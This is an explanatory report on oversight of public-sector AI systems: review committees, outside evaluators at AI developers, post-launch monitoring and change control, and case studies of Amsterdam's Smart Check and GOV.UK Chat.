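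New South Wales requires agencies to refer every high-risk or critical system to its AI Review Committee. The committee's advice is not binding, and agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. The federal government announced a similar committee in June 2026. According to DTA's *About the AI Review Committee*, it gives non-binding advice before deployment on systems with a high residual risk and on others that agencies consider sensitive, novel or complex. It can also review how an agency handled a serious incident, so it may learn whether earlier advice was sound.

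There is a good argument for giving a committee an advisory role without a veto. If it could block a launch, officials might treat its approval as the end of their own responsibility, and a committee that meets four times a year would delay many harmless projects. The weakness is that an agency can go ahead against the advice. Mandatory referral also depends on agencies answering their own assessments honestly. In 2024 Abigail Boyd, a member of the New South Wales parliament, asked whether police had used self-assessment to declare a facial recognition tool "not risky", and said that police had admitted doing no tests for bias. The department in charge of the AI framework suggested asking the police, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024).

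The benefits office could keep the advisory model and add two rules. The senior responsible owner would have to answer each recommendation in writing, and the sorter could not start a riskier stage until the review was over. The project could continue during the review as long as clerks still read every letter, since little can go wrong while they do.

Britain's model doesn't make clear who has the final say on a launch. CDDO has the departmental assurance board approve it, but its table of responsibilities makes the senior responsible owner accountable for the decision and lists the board among those to consult. If the board refused and the owner wanted to go ahead, both could cite the same document in support.

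### Outside evaluators at AI developers

In an accord with the White House, companies that build the most capable AI models have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

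Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says it is in early discussions with several other organisations.

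A month before Anthropic's announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement would not be a real check. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism is largely right about power, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a launch.

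Publication still has some effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about the danger that models could automate AI research. It published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, with an appendix on the differences. However, a company can improve its risk report without changing any decision about a model.

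*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors check these decisions. The auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, and can in principle see everything. They would look for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or substantially altered a decision. They would also check whether the company ever deployed a model despite unresolved concerns or dissent, and whether the model it released is identical to the one it tested. An outside specialist could do part of the work under an internal head of audit, which would keep secrets safer than full outsourcing but raise more doubts about independence. The paper does not report a trial at any company.

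These checks would suit the benefits office well. An auditor could ask for the last ten gate decisions and what each one changed. If none of them changed anything, either the projects needed no changes or the gate has no effect.

### Sunk costs and gates that never stop a project

A gate can also fail because people don't want to waste the money already spent. Suppose the office has spent £300,000 on the sorter, needs another £60,000 to launch it, and now expects benefits worth only £40,000. Launching would lose a further £20,000. The £300,000 is gone either way, so it should play no part in the decision.

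In practice, money already spent often affects whether people continue a project. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an airline company whose new plane was 90% complete when a competitor brought out a better one. 85% chose to spend the last of the research money on finishing it. When others read a version with no earlier spending, only 17% chose to put the same money into such a plane. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had business students divide research money between parts of a company. Students gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves than when somebody else had. Both studies used hypothetical decisions, but they suggest that the board that approved the pilot should not be the only judge of whether it succeeded.

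It can also be rational to continue a project at a late stage. If the benefits were worth £100,000, the office should spend the last £60,000, even though a £360,000 project would not have been worth starting for that return. Late gates should therefore pass more projects than early ones, and a high pass rate at the last gate doesn't prove that the reviewers are weak. Stopping a bad project early is far cheaper than stopping it late. WA Government (2025) tells agencies to make their first assessment before they invest or commit themselves publicly, and Kim and colleagues conclude that a review at the idea stage may be the most valuable one if an organisation can hold only a few.

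Srivastava adds a useful check by asking, before a pilot begins, whether any result could change the next decision. In one invented case, a $140,000 pilot of a system that issues refunds after human approval seemed to offer information worth about $335,000, the most of any candidate. But at the scale the company wanted, the system would exceed the permitted risk whatever the pilot found. Under the framework, the company should therefore redesign the project before paying for a pilot.

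Outsiders can't easily tell whether a gate would ever stop a project. Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the New South Wales committee passed a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes first. The changes suggest that the reviews had some effect. If those twelve were all the projects the committee considered, the lack of refusals is only weak evidence that it would never refuse one. A committee that refuses one project in five on average would still pass twelve in a row about 7% of the time, though it would be very unlikely to pass 50 in a row. Agencies may also have dropped their worst ideas before anyone reviewed them.

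Governments sometimes stop AI projects, as Amsterdam did after a pilot. A department that has never stopped one could test its reviewers. Once a year, somebody outside the board could submit an invented evidence pack along with the real ones. The pack would contain a serious flaw, such as a skim that no clerk has time to do. The board members would agree to this in advance, as the clerks do with planted letters, but would not know which project was invented until after they had voted.

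## Keeping the evidence true after launch

The board approves one release of the letter sorter, tested on past letters and backed by clerks who skim the unflagged pile every evening. The software, the incoming letters and the clerks' routine can all change within months, while the evidence pack stays as it was at approval. Someone with the authority to stop the system therefore has to keep comparing it with what the board approved.

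### Why an approval expires

Suppose the government introduces a heating grant in October. People start writing that "the meter has run out", a phrase that hardly appears in the letters the sorter was trained on, and the sorter marks many of these letters as routine. The tests used to approve the sorter contained almost no such letters.

Staff also find new uses for a system. At launch, the sorter flags about 62 of the 800 letters that arrive each week, and about 15 of the flagged letters are urgent. The other three-quarters are false alarms, which cause the clerks little trouble. But the board didn't consider two other ways staff might use the flags. If the housing department uses the list to decide whom to visit, most of its visits will go to people with no emergency. A caseworker might also tell a caller that an unflagged letter can't be urgent.

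If the office rents its model, the supplier can change that too, sometimes without telling anyone.

For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and of officials from more than ten US agencies. Participants broadly agreed that monitoring after launch is necessary, but agreed much less on how to do it. They lacked agreed ways to set baselines and thresholds, and often had no correct answers to compare a live system's output with. One participant found it unclear what anyone planned to do after a monitor detected something odd.

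### Handing the sorter to the service team

The people who built a system usually move on, so the people who run it need a record of what normal operation looks like. *Beyond the Questionnaire* treats the handover between them as a separate phase. The project team records the mix of inputs, the first performance figures, the alert thresholds and the known odd cases. It also agrees who will monitor the system and how often, and then both teams sign.

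The benefits office should record most of this during the pilot, while clerks still read every letter. After launch, it learns of a miss only through the skim or a complaint. The handover sheet might look like this (the figures are invented).

| What the office counts | Baseline | Alert | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters not in English | 200 a week | Outside 160–240 | Check the results by language |
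| Letters flagged as urgent | 62 a week | Outside 39–85 | Check the scanner and the latest release |
| Urgent letters the sorter missed and the skim caught | 3 a month | 7 or more in a month | Read the missed letters and look for a pattern |
| Evenings without a skim | None | 3 in a month | Clerks go back to reading every letter in full |
| Urgent letters that wait more than a day | 4 a year | 3 in a month | Pause the sorter |

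The bands in the first two rows extend about three standard deviations on each side. If a share *p* of 800 letters gets a flag, the standard deviation is √(800*p*(1 − *p*)), or 7.6 for the sorter. Chance alone would take the weekly count outside 39–85 about once in seven years. With bands of two standard deviations, the office would detect changes sooner but get about two false alerts a year. Real post varies more than this formula assumes, because a charity may send 40 letters at once and December is always heavy. The office should widen the bands to fit the variation it saw in the pilot.

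The number of flags is a poor measure of missed letters. If the sorter's miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the weekly count of flags would fall by less than one. The skim would show the change much better, because clerks would catch about six missed letters a month instead of three. With an alert set at seven a month, the office would still take two and a half months on average to notice the change, and would get a false alert about once every 30 months. An alert at six would cut the average delay to just under two months, but the office would get one false alert a year.

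The skim is therefore both a control and a way to measure how many urgent letters go unflagged. An office that ends it to save money can't replace it with a small random sample, because only about one unflagged letter in 920 is urgent. A clerk who read 100 unflagged letters a week would find an urgent one about every nine weeks.

The sheet must also name who may switch the sorter off. CDDO makes the service owner accountable for monitoring and incidents, but that person may be reluctant to stop a service they have just launched. The office could let the head of the post room switch the sorter off without asking permission, and let only the senior responsible owner switch it back on.

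### An alert in October

Three weeks after the heating grant starts, the clerks find the month's seventh missed letter. That afternoon, the head of the post room checks the skim record to see whether the clerks have been reading more carefully than usual, then reads the seven letters. Five mention a meter or the grant. The weekly number of flags has stayed within its band throughout.

From the next morning, a word search sends every letter containing "meter", "heating" or "grant" to a clerk, however the sorter classifies it. This takes an hour to set up and only adds human reading, so the handover sheet should allow it without a meeting. Clerks also go back through October's unflagged letters. If the skim catches nine in ten misses, the seven known misses suggest that about one more has not been found.

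The service owner tells the senior responsible owner and updates the risk register. If the missing letter came from a family who spent a week without heat, the office may have a serious incident. CDDO requires departments to report the most serious incidents within 24 hours to their information risk owner, their data protection officer and the central board.

The developers then add heating letters to the training and test data and retrain the sorter. They don't change the baseline until reviewers have accepted the new version, because a team that adjusts its baseline after every alert will stop getting alerts even if the service keeps getting worse.

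### Five kinds of update

Retraining is one of five kinds of change in CDDO's model, and the required response grows with the risk tier.

| Change | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or settings | A colleague reviews and logs it | Review and standard tests | A change board approves it, then a small-scale release | As R3, plus a rehearsed switch back and no changes in freeze periods |
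| Retraining | Compare with the baseline | Repeat the evaluation | Repeat the full validation, with expert review | Independent validation, with provision for an external audit |
| New version of the team's own model | Version number and change log | Repeat the evaluation and check service levels | Gradual release with an off switch | "Quarterly re-certification supersedes" |
| Supplier changes the model | Tell the owner | Repeat tests and measure any change in bias | Pause, revalidate, update the public record | Halt until revalidated and signed off by the senior responsible owner |
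| Documents the system looks things up in | Spot check | Compare unsupported claims with the baseline | Expert panel and a test of factual accuracy | Expert panel, independent evaluation and a check of citations |

For every tier, CDDO forbids silent updates and requires a record of each change. When a supplier makes the change, the service is subject to a "presumption to pause" until someone has revalidated it. This is the right default, since a changed model has not passed any gate.

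The table and the rules around it don't fully agree. The presumption to pause applies to all tiers, yet an R1 team only has to tell the owner. In R4, it is unclear whether a new version must wait for the next quarterly review or may go live and be reviewed afterwards. The second option would be weaker than the R3 rule. The sorter is in R3, so every retraining requires full validation. Its team would do better to retrain each quarter than every two weeks, and rely on word searches in between.

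Pausing the sorter also does harm. If revalidation takes two weeks and the office goes back to opening letters in order of arrival, 32 urgent letters will join the ordinary queue. The office could keep using the sorter's order but have clerks read every letter in full by the evening. It would then no longer rely on the sorter to catch urgent letters, and the tenant facing eviction might still get help sooner.

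### Detecting a supplier's change

A presumption to pause works only if the office knows that the supplier has changed something. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a cheap way to detect changes in a language model rented over the internet. Such a model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some suppliers return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text.

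To check whether a model has changed, the researchers send it the single letter "x" every hour and ask for one token. They average the log probability of each candidate token over two consecutive periods, then average the gaps between periods across all the tokens. To see whether the result could be chance, they shuffle the readings between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. In tests on deliberately altered models, they could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

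They then watched 189 rented models from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per model every 14 months. The suppliers did not confirm these changes. Two did not answer questions, and two replied that they could not share details. The method is also limited because only 23% of the models that responded on a large marketplace returned these probabilities.

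Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes in a model from its output text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. If their scores differ by *d*, the odds between them are e^(*d*/*T*), where *T* is a setting that controls randomness, so a tie gives even odds. With *T* at 0.01, a change that moves one score by only 0.05 makes the odds 148 to 1, and a prompt that used to produce two answers equally often now almost always produces the same one.

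To find prompts on which a model is tied between two answers, the researchers try very short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later run each prompt three more times. They use five because a single unchanged tie gives the same answer three times running in a quarter of cases, while all five would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers found usable prompts for 78% of 131 rented models. In a separate 23-day trial, 8 of 53 models showed lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice that the supplier had redirected customers to a different model.

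So a team that rents its model can often detect a lasting change for less than a dollar a year. It still won't know whether the new model misses more urgent letters. To find out, the office needs to run the model on a fixed set of old letters after every alarm and at regular intervals. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes something similar for research papers, with a small set of fixed checks that anyone can rerun later.

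Intermittent faults are much harder to catch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and later 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, an office sending 15 test questions a day would have hit the fault about once every eight days and probably dismissed it as noise. A customer whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to be sent there again, so one office could have had a bad week while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and the company began to investigate because users kept complaining. At the benefits office, those complaints would come from the clerks doing the skim.

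A contract can cover some of what tests miss. *Beyond the Questionnaire* suggests that public buyers require version numbers, change logs and access to raw logs. The office should also ask for advance notice of each new version and the right to keep using the old one until it has tested the new one.

### Re-certification and retirement

Some changes don't trigger an alert, so a live system also needs reviews on fixed dates. CDDO's model calls for re-certification every quarter in R4, and possibly in R3. The senior responsible owner is accountable for it, a senior technologist does the work, and the departmental board advises. CDDO doesn't specify what the review should contain.

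One quarter's results would be weak evidence of the sorter's accuracy, because only about 200 urgent letters arrive in a quarter. If the sorter missed ten, and the office knew about all ten, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 2.7% to 9%. Four quarters at the same rate would narrow this to between 3.7% and 6.7%. The office should therefore judge accuracy on a rolling year and use each quarterly meeting mainly for questions that need no statistics, such as who read the unflagged letters last week and whether anyone outside the post room uses the flags. CDDO also has assessors ask whether AI is still the most cost-effective way to meet the need, and that question is worth repeating.

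Eventually the system will no longer be needed. If most people move to an online form and the post falls to 10,000 letters a year, clerks will have 40 a day and can read them all in a morning. For this stage, CDDO asks only for an "exit plan". The AI Playbook, the British government's general guidance on using AI, is better because it includes a final stage for closing a system down and recording what the team learned.

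Before closing down the sorter, the office has to warn anyone who relies on the flags, including the housing department if it did borrow the list. It should delete the training letters once it has no lawful reason to keep them. But it should keep the decision log, the test results and the last release for as long as somebody could still complain that a letter went unread. The corrected labels and the list of failures would help the next office that wants a sorter.

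### Where four frameworks are thin

The June 2026 comparison in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, which found guidance concentrated before launch, also shows how far that guidance covers each later phase. In it, Chakraborty coded four frameworks against four phases of a system's life. "Dense" means that a framework names an activity and describes how to do it, "partial" that it only names the activity, and "implicit" that a reader has to infer it. Chakraborty never used the fourth code, "absent".

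| Phase | NIST risk framework | OECD principles | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Setting the baseline | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Live operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Learning shared between organisations | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

Two of the four frameworks cover live operation in some detail, but the four offer little guidance on baselines and shared learning. A department can follow the Playbook's advice on dashboards and still have nothing to compare the figures with. When the benefits office discovers that its sorter misses letters about meters, no framework gives it a way to warn another office with the same product. Practice has similar gaps. Only 11 of the 146 questions in the British questionnaire concern monitoring and maintenance, and auditors found monitoring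 missing at the Australian tax office.

The comparison has weaknesses. Chakraborty chose the four phases and did all the coding alone. A framework that treats baseline-setting as part of monitoring will seem to cover it poorly when baseline-setting is scored separately. Chakraborty also runs a company that builds tools for setting baselines and monitoring, and discloses this as a material conflict of interest. The article and section references for every code are published, so readers can check the coding.

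The paper's model, which adds the two thin phases to existing practice, has been discussed with officials about six times but not trialled. Chakraborty sketches a trial in three to five departments, with at least 18 months of measurement after they adopt the model. It would record how quickly departments notice a problem and how often the same problem recurs elsewhere. There is no evidence yet that the model improves either.

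### Two laws on changing an approved system

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty. A company that supplies a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

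Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The article on monitoring is outside the postponed chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats it as in force since August 2026 for many of those products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is unclear whom the monitoring duty binds until they apply. The Omnibus also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027.

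Systems already on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives a supplier a reason to leave a known flaw unfixed, because redesigning a system to read handwriting better could make it subject to the full set of duties. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one and what result it must reach, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly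 affect safety or effectiveness.

The benefits office could borrow this idea. Its board might approve quarterly retraining for a year, provided each new version finds at least as many of 300 sealed urgent letters as the launch version did, with a gap of no more than 5 points between language groups. A version that fails would go back to the board, as would any plan to extend sorting to emails or phone messages.

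The American approach is better suited to software that changes often, because people argue about what counts as good enough before anyone has a new version to defend. The European definition leaves more room for dispute afterwards about whether a change was substantial. Both laws focus on changes to the product, and halving the post room staff does not change the product. The AI Act separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it, so an office that kept the sorter but dismissed the clerks who check it could break that rule without changing the software.

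## Two projects followed through their stages

Outsiders can rarely follow a government AI project from its first goals to its end, but Smart Check and GOV.UK Chat are exceptions. Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and shelved it after a live pilot in 2023. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services. In 2026, after more than two years of trials, the government opened it to everyone who uses its mobile app.

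### Smart Check's goals and model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to do the caseworker's initial check. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

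The city's documents set out four aims: to investigate fewer applicants, to reject a higher share of those it investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than the caseworkers. The third aim came after a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, faced false accusations. The government resigned over it in 2021.

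Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine" for Smart Check, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so staff can see what raised a score. The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Staff could see that a second address had raised someone's score, but not whether second addresses were more common among migrants.

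The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff had labelled these partly by subjective judgement, so the model could copy their prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The benefits office would have a similar problem if half the letters used to train its letter sorter were urgent.

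### The first bias test and the reweighting

To test for fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model flagged by mistake. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the harm of investigations without cause evenly. The team then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model.

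| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged by mistake, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged by mistake, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistakes, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, a non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely than a Dutch applicant to be flagged by mistake. Among people whose applications were in order, the difference was 70%. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate (the figures imply 40%, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants). An honest applicant would probably care more about the third row than the second. By the last row, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. This kind of conflict between fairness measures arises whenever groups' underlying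 rates differ.

The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

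The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. For Western applicants, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and traits that tended to go with a non-Western nationality.

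After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and the same was true of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth a closer look. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting put full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, at a greater disadvantage. The city told the journalists that it had never checked whether applicants had children.

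Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the correction might not protect people who belonged to several groups at once. A model that is fair to migrants on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular districts. A team can test a few such combinations, but the groups soon become too small to measure.

### The objections of welfare recipients

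The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a 15-member committee that advises the city on behalf of people on welfare, and it includes recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings.

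In response to the council's comments, the team cut the number of inputs and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and took no further part. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city also wanted to catch serious errors, so the 3% figure understates the share of applications the model was meant to flag, but most of the people it scored would still have done nothing wrong.

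Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. He may be right, but that doesn't address the council's argument about proportion. The project continued. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a research listing from July of that year, says the council gave "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use but doesn't mention that the council asked the city to stop.

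Elected members had even less influence. The city informed its council about the project in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said councillors were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in 2023, but sources differ on the dates. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, gives April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

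The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction.

| Who got more mistaken flags | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Not corrected | Women, by 22% |

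Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications, since the model had learned from data full of suspicious ones. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction, though part of the change may have been chance. If women and men each made up half of the 1,600 applicants and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten, a 22% difference could easily be chance, but not if it wrongly flagged three men in ten.

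Accounts conflict on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers. MIT Technology Review reported that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register may explain the difference, because it describes an enforcement officer checking each application the model had flagged. That is a human review, but it can't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

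Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for Amsterdam, told the city council in late November 2023, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, another page by the same journalists, puts the end in autumn 2024, but both detailed accounts give November 2023. The register lists September 2023 as the system's end date. The team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

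### Whether the late stop was a success

One reading is that the gate worked as intended. The city had said what it wanted from the model, tested it on a limited number of people, found that it failed and abandoned it despite four years of work. Many organisations would have granted the team's request for another year. De Koning said the aim had been to "see if it was going to work", not to continue whatever happened.

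The Participation Council's members interpreted it differently. They had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, before the first bias test had produced results. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of a discriminatory system was one reason the council had opposed the pilot. On this view, the city spent about half a million euros on the project and exposed nearly 1,600 applicants to a faulty model, only to confirm what the people affected had already said.

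A third view is that stopping the project settled very little, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

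The first two readings concern different questions. The pilot was a reasonable test of whether the model was accurate and fair, and its result was clear, at least on accuracy. But the Participation Council had asked whether the city should score every applicant at all, and no pilot result could settle that, because even a perfectly fair and accurate model would have scored every applicant to find a small minority. Somebody with democratic authority needed to decide the question, and the obvious time was spring 2022, when the Participation Council's letter and the first bias results were both available. The city council might have overruled the objection, but it was never given the chance to decide.

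The city could also have learned much of what the pilot showed without risk to applicants. Before the pilot, it could have run the reweighted model on new applications while caseworkers kept making the decisions, and had experts recheck the flagged cases without consequences, as it had done for the first model. It should have been able to tell from the number of flags alone that the threshold was too low. The late stop was better than none, but the city could have stopped at least one gate earlier.

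### GOV.UK Chat's trials

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. When someone asks a question, the system searches GOV.UK for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The system then runs a separate check on the answer before showing it to the user with links to the source pages.

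The Government Digital Service (GDS) widened access in steps. Its report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a first trial with five phases of about two weeks each. The first three were internal and included colleagues trying to break the system. GDS then opened the trial to a dozen users, and later invited 1,000. Two public pilots followed.

| Trial | Users | What GDS measured | What it found | What changed afterwards |
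|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, by invitation | 1,000 invited | 157 survey responses, experts' scores for a sample of answers | Nearly 70% found it useful, but accuracy was too low and some answers were invented | Long pages split into sections, filters on questions, an introduction that warns of errors |
| From November 2024, on the website | 10,136 | 99 usability tests with timed tasks, 15 diaries, 576 surveys, 1,084 scored answers | Some people got no answer because of how they phrased the question | The system asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous |
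| October 2025, in the app | 641 | 1,338 answers to in-scope questions, reactions of 144 people to different speeds, 45 survey responses | 73% found it useful, and people were happier with faster answers | Release to all app users, and work on faster answers |

In the 2023 trial, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this. A wrong answer from the government can therefore do more damage than the same answer from an ordinary chatbot. Before the second trial, the Government Digital Service (GDS) added an introduction explaining the risk and a link below each answer so that users could check it. Tax officials also scored answers as the team worked on them, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The second trial began on pages for businesses, with a waiting list so that GDS could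 control the number of users.

Later changes affected every part of the system. The Government Digital Service describes a first step that sorts messages into greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance can answer. The search now ranks pages partly by how current and authoritative they are. If GOV.UK answers only part of a question, the system gives that part and points to the nearest guidance. The team avoids fixes for single questions because the system has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. This also helps avoid tuning the system to its test questions.

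Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% before the launch. The Government Digital Service (GDS) acknowledges that this was partly due to better models. The first trial used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the second used GPT-4o, and the app pilot used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody has published how much accuracy would have risen if GDS had changed only the models.

Users' opinions barely changed in the same period. In 2023 nearly 70% found the system useful and just under 65% were satisfied, compared with 73% and 64% in the app pilot. The pilot survey had 45 responses, so the true share who found the system useful could be as low as 59% or as high as 84%. Even a large survey would be a poor measure of accuracy, because people who already knew the right answer would have had no reason to ask.

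GDS concluded that Chat saves people time, but the saving depends on what they would otherwise use. In 2023, GDS did not compare Chat with ordinary search. Later research found Chat faster and easier than browsing the site alone, but only "comparable" to using the site's search box, according to the transparency record from DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. Users found Chat a better starting point for exploring a topic because it can combine information from several pages.

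The gates are harder to see than the trials. GDS wrote that accuracy in 2023 was below the level needed for a site like GOV.UK, but didn't say what score would be high enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 90% met a target set in advance or whether GDS decided that 90% was high enough after seeing the result.

### Where GOV.UK Chat stands now

In January 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) announced in *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) that it would release Chat in the app first and then across the website. It switched Chat on for app users on 26 March without publicity, to see how the safeguards worked in normal use. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the following weeks, and performance matched the pilot's. GDS officially launched Chat on 14 May.

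Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who have to opt in to use Chat. Helplines stay open for those who need them, according to the government announcement *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), confirmed that Chat was still part of the app at the start of September. GDS had planned to start testing ways to offer Chat on the website later in 2026, but has not announced a launch there.

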